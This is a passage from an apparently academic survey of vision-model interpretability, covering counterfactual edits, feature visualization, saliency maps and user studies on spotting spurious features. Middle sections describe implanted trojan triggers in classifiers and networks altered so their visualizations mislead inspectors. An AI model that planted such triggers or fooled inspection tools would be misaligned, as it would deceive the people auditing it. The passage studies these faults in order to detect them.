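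The researchers tested whether people could recognise the edits. Participants watched short animations of two edits and had to match one to further examples, so guessing would be right half the time. The table compares StylEx with an earlier method that looked for similar edits in a generator trained without the classifier. It also gives the share of pictures for which changing up to ten features flipped the classifier's answer.

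| Classifier | Recognised, earlier method | Recognised, StylEx | Answers flipped, earlier method | Answers flipped, StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% | 14.3% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% | 16.9% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% | 14.6% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% | 1.0% | 25.0% |

To show which feature a classifier depends on, an edit must change the classifier's answer as well as be recognisable to people. In the leaf images, people recognised the two methods' edits almost equally well, but the earlier method's edits rarely changed the classifier's answer. Those edits would have clearly shown a teacher features that the classifier hardly used.

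In a second test, people described each edit in one to four words. For the edit that most affected perceived age, all of them mentioned glasses. The researchers didn't ask whether glasses should affect a judgement of age. Asking this would have made the test an audit of the classifier, one of the uses of edited images that Shukla (2025) explores in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*.

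StylEx replaces the list of features with whatever its generator can draw, so it could not reveal that a classifier relied on snow if the generator had never learned to draw snow. When the researchers trained a generator on pictures of retinas without involving the classifier, it drew only healthy retinas. Its edits flipped none of the classifier's answers, compared with 100% for the full system.

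Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested more directly whether edited images help people see what a classifier uses. They invented two animals made of blocks that differed in leg position, and trained a network on pictures in which colour and block shape also partly predicted the right answer. Participants judged whether each of five features mattered to the network. One group saw pictures gradually edited from one animal into the other, and another saw unedited pictures sorted by how confidently the network had classified them.

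The group with edited pictures was right 84.5% of the time and the group with sorted pictures 80.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The edits helped people notice that the network relied on colour (82.3% against 59.2%). But only 79.0% of those who saw edited pictures realised that the background was irrelevant, compared with 95.8% of those who saw sorted pictures. The edits had slightly altered the background along with the features that mattered, and some participants took this as a sign that the network was using the background.

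This result casts some doubt on how much the robot's owner gains from an edit. Peng and colleagues compared edited scenes with a single failure. An owner who watched the robot succeed and fail with a dozen different mugs might work out that glass was the problem without an editor or a list. Sixt and colleagues also found in early trials that people judged a network fit to use even when they knew it was biased, so a teacher may see clearly that a learner has acquired the wrong concept and still accept it.

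Restricting the edit to part of the picture is one way to avoid stray changes. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) let the user mark the region that the system may alter. This makes the cause harder to misread, but the user must already suspect the right region, such as the ground in the wolf photographs.

Edits can also reveal what a learner ignores. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained a program to play the video game Space Invaders without being able to see its own ship. They altered frames just enough for the program to choose a different action. These edits never moved the ship, because its position had no effect on the program's choices. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports the same pattern with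 another editing method, and finds that edits for a program that could see its ship sometimes moved it.

Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning tried to tell the two programs apart, first from videos and then after studying 20 frames. Half saw edited frames, and half saw real frames in which the program had acted differently. Both groups improved significantly, and Olson and colleagues conclude that the edited frames worked better. The participants knew that one program had a faulty sensor, and they chose its blind spot from four options. Before the final question, they also saw a chart of their earlier answers, which many found helpful, so the frames may not account for all of the improvement.

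### When the person edits the scene

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) reverses the arrangement. The robot repeats the same movement while the person changes the scene until that movement becomes acceptable. For example, if the arm passes over a laptop, the person moves the laptop out of the way.

A person usually corrects a robot by pushing its arm. Pushing the arm away from a laptop may also move it further from the edge of the table, lengthen its path and change its posture, and the robot can't tell which of these changes the person wanted. Moving only the laptop, while the arm's movement stays the same, avoids this ambiguity because no other feature can explain the person's preference. Some preferences are also impossible to express by moving the robot, such as wanting it to keep a cup away from a laptop.

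Ngui and colleagues tested the idea on a robot that had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When trained on corrections to the arm, all four of their models instead learned to avoid the area where both objects had been. When the scene was edited to move the laptop but not the cup, a model that measured the arm's position relative to each object learned nearly the right rule. Two models that had to learn the relations between objects avoided too wide an area. The fourth, an existing method, had too little information about the scene to connect the edit with the laptop.

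A fixed list of features therefore limits this arrangement too. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The existing method had no input for whether a cup was open, so it learned the same rule for open and closed cups. The newer models could learn the difference because the researchers had entered "open" by hand as a property of each object. If a person swapped a full cup for an empty one and the robot had no entry for "full", it could not detect the correction, even though the change would be clear to the person.

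The person would also need to find out what the robot had concluded from the edit, because two of the models learned to avoid too much. The robot could show this by editing a scene itself, for instance by moving the laptop to the nearest place where the robot would no longer change course. Ngui and colleagues did not include this step. They also made all the corrections themselves, and plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

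## Generated images of what a vision network has learned

An edited photograph keeps most of the original, so a teacher sees the learner's concept only as a difference between two pictures. In feature visualization, a computer instead builds an image from scratch to get the strongest possible response from one part of a network, and nobody has to list the features beforehand. But people have trouble interpreting these images, and the images don't always reflect how the network responds to ordinary photographs.

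### Building an image from noise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explained the method in *Feature Visualization* (2017). They build each image for one unit, which can be an element inside the network or its output for a class such as "wolf". Given an image, the unit produces a number called its activation, which is high when the unit responds strongly. The computer starts with random noise and works out which small change to each pixel would raise the activation. It makes these changes and repeats the process many times, leaving the network unchanged.

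With no other constraint, the result is an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that nevertheless activate the unit very strongly. The computer therefore maximises

a(x) − λR(x),

where R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ sets how much the penalty counts. One common penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a speckled image has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 8, while a smoother image of an ear has an activation of 7 and a penalty of 2. If λ is 0, the speckles win. If λ is 1, they score only 2 and the ear scores 5.

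This penalty also discourages real edges, which are sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. A second approach shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A third approach uses an image generator that has learned what photographs look like. This approach gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't tell which parts came from the network and which from the generator.

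The penalty removes speckles, but the image may still look like nothing in the training data. The computer searches for the image that produces the strongest response from a unit, and that response may be far stronger than its response to any real photograph. For example, if a unit responds to eyes, an image crowded with eyes may activate it more than any face would.

A single image can also give too narrow an idea of what a unit responds to. One image in *Feature Visualization* suggested that a unit responded to the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single concept would describe it.

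### Predicting what activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these images help people predict a network's behaviour. Ten people saw reference images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with real photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. With the photographs, they were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

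In a second experiment, with 23 people, scores were again higher with photographs than with generated images. They were 91% and 72% with a full set of reference images, and 73% and about 65% with only one. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. All these scores came from easy questions, because the two new photographs were from opposite ends of the unit's range.

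Supporters could still argue that synthetic images show what causes a unit to respond. A dog's eyes nearly always appear with a dog's face, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering part of a photograph with a plain square in each of two copies. The square was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. The study involved 323 crowd workers, and the main comparison used 50 for each kind of reference image.

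Chance was again 50%, but people who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 67%, and photographs and the other kinds of reference image did about as well. Choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered would have been right 63% of the time. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the crowd workers. Covering part of an image with a square of fixed size is a crude way to remove a cause, but if synthetic images isolated causes well, they should still have had some advantage.

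Two years later, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), the same group tested whether larger networks were easier to understand. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable numbers, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of one million. People again chose between two photographs, so guessing would score 50%. With photographs as references, they scored about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs wherever the researchers compared them.

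They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by choosing test photographs with less extreme activations. People's accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and also dropped a lot with photographs. This matters for teach-back because a teacher wants to know how the learner will handle ordinary cases, most of which don't produce an extreme response.

People probably gave some of the correct answers in these experiments without understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which showed almost nothing about what it responded to. People were still right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. Apparently they could rule out the test photograph that looked like the weakly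 activating references. The second network had scored lower in 2023 (80% against 83%), but its score was further above its control result. This shortcut can't fully explain the advantage of photographs over synthetic images, because photographs also worked better when Borowski and colleagues showed only strongly activating references.

### Naming an implanted fault

A person who can predict a unit's activation may still not notice that the network has learned the wrong concept. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They implanted 12 faults in networks and tested whether people could identify them from synthesized images. Each fault linked a trigger to a wrong answer. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that led to the answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole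 picture, such as the look of jellybeans. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork in a photograph, which could make the network answer "cicada".

The researchers tested nine ways of synthesizing images, including four versions of feature visualization. For each method, 100 people looked at its images for every fault and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

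No single method helped people find the right trigger more than half the time overall, and none worked for the visual styles. One version of feature visualization was among the best methods when the researchers aimed it at the network's output for the wrong answer, but images of individual units inside the network were less useful. A trigger probably affects many units, so images of a few of them can easily distract people from it. Combining all nine methods gave the highest score, though not by a statistically significant margin.

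A score of 50% with eight options includes some lucky guesses. If k is the share of people who really recognised the trigger and everyone else guessed at random, then

k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.5,

so k is about 0.43. This corresponds to fd in the formula for false acceptance, the share of mistakes that the restatement shows and the teacher also notices. The experiment can't separate f from d. Someone may have missed the fork because the image didn't contain anything like one, or because they didn't recognise it.

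A teacher outside the experiment would usually have a harder job, because the participants knew that each network had a fault and the right answer was always on the list. Casper and colleagues also point out that implanted faults tend to be unusually strong, which may make them easier to find than faults a network picks up by accident. The study included only faulty networks, so it doesn't show how often people would report a fault that wasn't there.

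### Images that don't match ordinary behaviour

A teacher can interpret a synthesized image correctly and still be wrong about what the network has learned. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this first with networks they had deliberately altered. Visualizations of these networks could show an unrelated image, such as the Mona Lisa, while the networks classified ordinary photographs almost exactly as before. A supplier could therefore deceive an inspector who relied on the visualizations.

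They then checked an unaltered network. A network processes an image in a series of layers, and two photographs of cats should activate more of the same units than a cat and an aeroplane do. The researchers set the similarity between photographs of the same class at 1 and between photographs of different classes at 0. On this scale, they measured the similarity between each class's visualization and real photographs of that class. It was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. There, a visualization of "cat" and a photograph of a cat activated units about as different as photographs of a pizza and a cat do. The similarity rose only in the last third.

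Some of the layers with low similarity respond to textures and parts of objects, which a useful picture of a cat should share with real cats. Differences in early layers may not matter much, because those layers respond to simple things such as edges. The check covered one network and one way of making visualizations, so other methods might pass it.

Even a perfect visualization of a unit shows only the picture that produces its highest activation, and perhaps the one that produces its lowest. Suppose two units have activations between 0 and 1, and both reach 1 for the same picture of a wolf in deep snow. One responds mostly to the snow, so its activation for a husky in snow is 0.9. The other responds mostly to the wolf, so its activation for the husky is 0.1. If the same picture also produces the lowest activation in both units, their visualizations are identical. A teacher who has only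 the visualizations can do no better than guess 0.5 for either unit's response to the husky.

Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a unit f with highest activation f_max and lowest activation f_min, a viewer can always guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees that the viewer can tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest. This is true even if the viewer knows that the function is monotonic, meaning it never reverses direction as an input increases. Full guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input. If the viewer knows that the activation changes very little between similar images, they can at least tell which extreme a new image is closer to.

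These results are about guarantees, so they don't contradict the 82% that people achieved in the first experiment. Real units may often behave more regularly than the worst case. But a visualization can't confirm that a network has learned the right concept. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations only to explore, together with real examples and other methods.

### Photographs and what they leave out

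Photographs are a strong choice when the teacher mainly cares about ordinary inputs. People predict activations better from photographs than from generated images, and every photograph is a case the network could encounter. A collection can also include images with weak and moderate activations, which a search for the maximum leaves out. Borowski and colleagues tested people on photographs, which could have favoured photographs as explanations. They argue that the test should use natural images because people mostly want to know how networks treat such images.

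The main argument on the other side, from Casper and colleagues, is that examples from a dataset can show only what the dataset contains. If no photograph in the collection has a fork in it, searching the collection won't reveal that forks make the network answer "cicada". Anyone who does have such a photograph can simply run the network on it and see the wrong answer. The snow classifier's mistake doesn't show up in its training photographs for a similar reason, since none of them shows snow without a wolf.

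Synthetic images can go beyond the dataset, but they don't seem to show people the causes of a network's answers as clearly as supporters hoped. The images are therefore more useful for suggesting a possible fault than for settling whether it exists. A teacher who sees something like a fork in a synthetic image can add a fork to an ordinary photograph and check whether the network's answer changes.

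One of the methods that Casper and colleagues introduced works in much this way. It synthesizes patches that cause a particular wrong answer, then searches a collection for natural images that the network represents similarly. It pastes these images into other photographs and keeps the pasted images that most reliably fool the network. The resulting counterexamples are made of things people can recognise, and the method was among the best in the experiment. The collection must still contain the feature somewhere, but it doesn't need to include a photograph that already shows the fault.

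### Newer images and written descriptions

More recent methods produce much clearer pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations inside the network have a similar distribution to those produced by real photographs, instead of making one activation as high as possible. This discourages repetition of the same pattern. In a study, 58 people rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well they matched a set of photographs, and described images in their own words. VITAL's images did considerably better than those from earlier methods in all three tasks.

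However, the naming task is a poor test for teach-back because the researchers scored each description by how close it was to the name of the class. If a network had learned to recognize snow instead of wolves, a faithful image would lead people to write "snow" and would get a low score. An image that looked like a wolf would score well and hide the mistake. The method also uses photographs of the class as its reference, so it may reproduce a snowy background whether or not the network relies on it.

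*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a program that turns a written prompt into a picture by gradually removing noise. It adjusts the words of the prompt until the pictures strongly activate the classifier's output for a class. A second model then uses captions of these pictures to write a report on what the classifier seems to rely on. If the system settled on a prompt about snow, a teacher could spot the problem from the words alone.

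In one study, 100 people compared the pictures with heatmaps of what the classifier responded to in real photographs. They more often judged DEXTER's pictures to be similar in meaning or context, and pictures from an older diffusion method to be similar in shape, texture or colour. The participants weren't looking for a fault, so the study doesn't show how often people would detect one. A diffusion model may also add snow to a picture of a wolf because wolves often appear in snow, and the written report could then wrongly attribute the snow to the classifier. Görgün and colleagues mention the same general problem as a reason for caution about generative models.

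Feature visualization is also spreading to image generators. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts it to diffusion models, which the original method couldn't handle because they make pictures step by step.

Checking written descriptions of individual units has become cheaper too. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units with their task would cost about $25,000. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a more efficient way to have crowd workers judge descriptions, which cut the estimated cost of one large study from $108,000 to $720. Of the five description methods in that study, Linear Explanations did best by a sizeable margin.

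Many units respond to a mixture of things, like the one for cats, foxes and cars, so researchers have also asked people to interpret features from a sparse autoencoder. This second network re-expresses the activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In blind ratings for *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), these features were consistently easier to interpret than single units. The researchers also ran a study with 16 people from outside the field to guard against expert bias.

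Colin and colleagues used such features in their main experiment. They showed people a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it was active. Some people then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The analysis covered 377 people and six networks. Two of the networks had learned from labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained more broadly and serve as a basis for many tasks.

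| Network | Training | Location score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions (higher = more similar) | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
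| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models were harder to interpret than ViT-B, which is about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features were. A teacher's confidence that they understand a picture is therefore a poor reason to accept what the learner has learned.

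Features that were active in a small area were generally easier to interpret. Across the six networks, the degree to which features were concentrated in this way had a correlation of 0.91 with the location score. Six networks are too few to settle the matter, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind for single units in 2023. Still, people can plausibly name something more easily when they can point to it. A feature spread over a whole picture may be harder to name, as were the visual styles that nobody could reliably identify in the implanted-fault experiment.

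## Whether users notice that a classifier relies on the wrong feature

The people who used synthesized images to look for implanted faults knew that every network had one, and the right answer was always on their list. Someone who inspects a classifier before a hospital starts to use it usually has neither advantage. Suppose an engineer receives a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag one hospital puts on its films. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether common explanation methods would help this engineer find the fault.

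### Judging a network that sorts dogs

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They judged networks that sorted photographs of dogs into breeds. Some networks were sound, and the researchers had made others faulty by adding an artificial signal to the training images of a single class. Across their experiments, the researchers used three such signals: a printed tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

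To check whether a network relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how often the network switched its answer to the class associated with the signal. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network for deployment, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"). The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups and warned only one group about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either one of three aids or only the network's answers.

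One aid was a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, a measure of how much the score for a class changes when each pixel changes slightly. Gradients tend to look speckled, so a method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the results:

M(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇F(x + nᵢ).

Here x is the image, nᵢ is the noise in copy i, F is the score for the class, and N is the number of copies, which was 50.

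TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", works with concepts that a person chooses, such as floppy ears. The person collects pictures of floppy ears, and a simple classifier learns to separate the network's activations for these pictures from its activations for others. This gives a direction, v, that stands for floppy ears inside the network. TCAV then calculates

∇ₕF · v,

where h is the network's activations. If the result is positive, moving the activations towards "floppy ears" raises the score for the breed. The user sees a score for each concept.

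The remaining aid ranked the training images by their influence on the network's answer for a particular photograph. It estimated how much the network's error on that photograph would change if a given training image had been given more weight in training. If the network relies on a tag, the most influential images for a tagged photograph should have tags too.

The table gives the median ratings.

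| Aid | Not warned, sound network | Not warned, faulty network | Warned, sound network | Warned, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group firmly rejected the faulty network without a warning, and only the group that used TCAV did so with one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the aids works against a fault the user doesn't already know about.

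The aids had some effect, since people who had not been warned gave the faulty network a median of 3 with any of them and 4 without. With the ranked training images, though, they also gave the sound network a 3. The warning may have made people more suspicious in general. Among TCAV users, it lowered the median by one point for both networks, from 3 to 2 for the faulty one and from 4 to 3 for the sound one. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, and they don't show how many people detected the fault, because someone can choose 3 without having noticed anything.

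Participants gave reasons for their ratings, but the researchers published no breakdown of the reasons. The same group did publish one for a smaller study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), which asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers looked at photographs of dogs, the network's answers and one of three kinds of saliency map. Across the three kinds of map, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a network that relied on the background, and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network.

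For each kind of map, most people who judged the background network said they based their decision on the map's failure to highlight the part of the image they expected. Some recommended the network anyway. Participants rejected a network that had learned from wrong labels much more firmly (medians of 1, 2 and 1), overwhelmingly because of its answers. A network that relies on a spurious signal can give correct answers throughout an inspection, in which case its answers don't reveal the problem.

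### The same aids without people

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) also measured whether the aids contained any evidence of the fault. They used X-rays of hands and knees as well as the dog photographs. For saliency maps, they scored visual similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

For hand X-rays with the tag, four kinds of saliency map from the faulty networks scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the blurred background, they scored only 0.13 to 0.21. An inspector might therefore see the tag in a map but would probably miss the blur.

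Maps from sound networks also partly highlighted the tag, even though these networks ignored it. Against the same ideal map, they scored 0.46 to 0.61 on tagged hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dog photographs. An inspector who rejected every network with a highlighted tag would therefore wrongly reject some sound ones.

The engineer with the knee X-rays may have only images without the tag. To imitate this, the researchers compared maps of untagged images from faulty and sound networks. If the maps looked alike, an inspector couldn't detect the fault from them. For the hand X-rays, one method scored 0.75 for similarity, but the other three scored only 0.35 to 0.39, so by the researchers' scale those maps differed considerably. These differences are of limited help to an inspector, who normally has the maps of only one network and can't know that they should look different. Two sound networks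 that start from different random numbers may also produce somewhat different maps.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers entered them as concepts, but it missed the blur even when they entered it. When they entered only the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, the concept rankings for a faulty network and a sound one were statistically indistinguishable, so an engineer who didn't think to test the tag would see nothing wrong in the chart.

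Training images ranked by influence revealed the problem only if the inspector chose a tagged image to explain. They could also falsely reassure the inspector that the network had learned a class well. All the tagged training images belonged to one class, so the most influential images matched the test image's class more often in a faulty network than in a sound one.

These measurements support the distinction between known and unknown faults more clearly than the ratings do. They also suggest that explanations are less necessary for known faults. Anyone who suspects that a network relies on the tag can add it to some ordinary X-rays and count how many answers change, without having to interpret a highlighted map. The researchers used this test to confirm that their networks were faulty. Explanations would be most valuable for faults that nobody has thought of, but these aids did worst on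 those faults.

### Guessing ages and guessing errors

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Some guessed without help, some first saw a neural network's guess, and some first saw both the guess and a saliency map.

The researchers used one accurate map and two bad ones. The accurate map came from the network that had made the guess, and mostly marked the eyes and lines on the face. One bad map came from a network trained on photographs in which background brightness varied with the person's age, so it often marked the background too. The other was a random patch near the edge of the picture. All three maps accompanied guesses from the same good network, so only the quality of the explanation differed.

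People who guessed without the network's help were wrong by 10.0 years on average. Seeing the network's guess reduced the average error to 8.4 years. With the accurate map added, the error was 8.0 years, and with the bad maps it was 8.5 and 8.7. None of the maps made a statistically significant difference compared with seeing only the network's guess, though the experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a one-year difference.

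Chu and colleagues defined trust as the distance between a participant's guess and the network's guess. No map changed this distance significantly either, even when the network was badly wrong. The results don't rule out a moderate effect, since random maps could have moved people's guesses up to about a year and a half further from the network's.

Not all of this should be called false acceptance, because the guesses came from a good network and someone who ignored a silly map and followed the guess was acting sensibly. It is harder to excuse how people rated the explanations when asked whether they were understandable and reasonable. On a scale of 1 to 7, they gave the accurate maps 5.37, the maps from the background network 5.05 and the random maps 4.71.

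In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) asked 150 online workers to identify a network's mistakes. Each worker saw a photograph with its correct label and was told that the network had misidentified it. The worker then tried to pick the network's wrong answer from five options. The other four were random labels, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Some workers also saw five saliency maps from three methods, with an explanation of each.

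The maps made people worse at the task. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without maps and 73% with them, but the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same photographs for two separate groups, and accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them.

The drop was larger when the network had probably relied on the scene, as when it labelled a bathroom with no curtain "shower curtain". On these mistakes, people's accuracy fell with maps from 75% to 54% in the first experiment and from 59% to 41% in the second. Both drops were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain because each condition had only 12 to 18 such photographs. This is the type of mistake a teacher would most want a map to reveal. When the network had used only part of an object, people did slightly better with maps, though the difference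 could be chance.

### Why people accept a faulty network

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues with evidence that explanations contain information about the fault but people can't see it. For each of three signals, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained another classifier to decide, from a single explanation, whether the network it explained was faulty.

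Given saliency maps from one set of pictures, this classifier was right at least 98.7% of the time for every signal, compared with 50% for guessing. On another set, it was right 72% to 83% of the time. It could succeed even with maps from pictures that didn't contain the signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could use.

The classifier had a large advantage over the engineer. It was trained on maps from 140 networks labeled "faulty" or "sound", and all the faulty ones relied on the same signal, so it learned what that particular fault looks like. The experiment shows that saliency maps can contain hidden evidence of a fault, but it is not an example of finding a previously unknown one.

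In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, most people saw that the maps marked the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended the network, so invisible evidence can't explain the result. They seem to have read the maps charitably, as did some of the people who guessed ages. One of them had noticed that the network recognised faces poorly, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Others gave little weight to a guess when its map marked the wall.

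Charity can't explain Shen and Huang's result, because their workers knew that every answer was wrong and did not have to approve of anything. The maps may not have shown clearly what the network was doing, or seeing five of them at once may have distracted workers from the photograph. Without maps, a worker could often do well by picking the option that looked most like the object.

The wording of the question matters too. Sixt and colleagues found in their early trials that a person can know that a network is biased and still call it fit for use. Someone can also guess an age without understanding the network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis, reports an older experiment in which people had to predict a classifier's answers, and uninformative maps made them do worse than having no explanation. Random maps made little difference to the guesses about age, so bad explanations probably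 do more harm when people have to rely on them.

In their main experiments, Sixt and colleagues asked about each feature directly instead of asking whether the network was fit for use, but a question about colour tells participants that colour might matter. Even with that hint, in a first study of 43 people who saw pictures sorted by the network's confidence, 86% recognised that leg position mattered but only 49% recognised that colour did, which is no better than guessing between two possible answers.

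The cause probably varies with the fault. When the fault is a blur that hardly appears in any map, the display is probably the problem. When a map clearly marks a wall or a bamboo forest, the problem is more how people interpret the map and what they have to decide. Researchers could separate noticing from approving by asking an open question about what the network relies on before asking whether to deploy it. The wolf and husky experiment came close to this, and nearly all its students mentioned snow after seeing the maps, though nobody had warned them about it. That is good evidence against the claim that people can never discover faults. But snow is conspicuous, and many of the students had mentioned it before they saw any map.

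### Better displays, training and checklists

These user studies date from 2022 or earlier and tested the displays of that time. Edited pictures already helped people notice colour in the experiment with block animals, and they have since become more realistic. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the edits must not be too subtle, each should ideally change a single concept, and together they should cover all the features the network uses. A newer display can still be worse than a plain one. When Sixt and colleagues showed people concepts that software had found inside the network, with the relevant regions highlighted, people were right about 32% of the time, well below the 50% they would have got by guessing.

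Training people to read the display might not help, since those participants had already watched three tutorial videos and passed comprehension tests. Chu and colleagues also mention earlier work on a different task, where training people to read saliency maps did not improve their performance when they could also see the network's answers.

Training might help more if it addressed a specific mistake. Many of Sixt and colleagues' participants expected every picture to fit a rule, so when they saw blue animals of both kinds, they concluded that colour was irrelevant. Most who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. People could learn in a few minutes that a network can lean towards one answer for blue animals without always giving it, but none of these studies tested whether knowing this would improve their judgement.

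A checklist of likely faults can turn some unknown faults into known ones. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses a test set with three kinds of spurious signal that could start such a list. A coloured square in the corner imitates the marks that appear on some photographs of skin. A background matched to the object imitates the settings where objects usually appear in everyday pictures. A tint over the whole image imitates differences between hospitals or cameras. An inspector could add each signal to ordinary images and count how many of the classifier's answers change.

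The test has to measure what the network uses, because a network may encode information without using it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work on clinical tasks in which networks often encoded a patient's age or sex, though this did not always lead to unfair predictions. Its own method looks for signs of reliance on an identified cue across a whole dataset, but the evidence is correlational. Changing the cue and checking whether the answers change is a more direct test.

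A checklist can only catch faults that are on it. If a list covered 70% of the faults that occur, and the tests caught 95% of those, about a third of all faults would still be missed. A hospital tag is an easy entry to think of now because similar signals have already misled researchers.

Software can search for features that one person might not think of. Adebayo and colleagues tried an early method that cuts images into segments and treats the segments as possible concepts. It picked out the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a more flexible system, which writes several hypotheses about a classifier's bias, runs experiments on all of them and revises the list. One of the paper's examples is a dog classifier that prefers white dogs. However,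 the system has an advantage over an unsuspecting engineer because its instructions include the goal of revealing biases and a list of some categories to consider.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks, without using human labels, for concepts that a network relies on for a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased data. It gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. For the wolf classifier, this method would require pictures of wolves in ordinary surroundings, and someone would have to gather them without knowing that snow was the problem.

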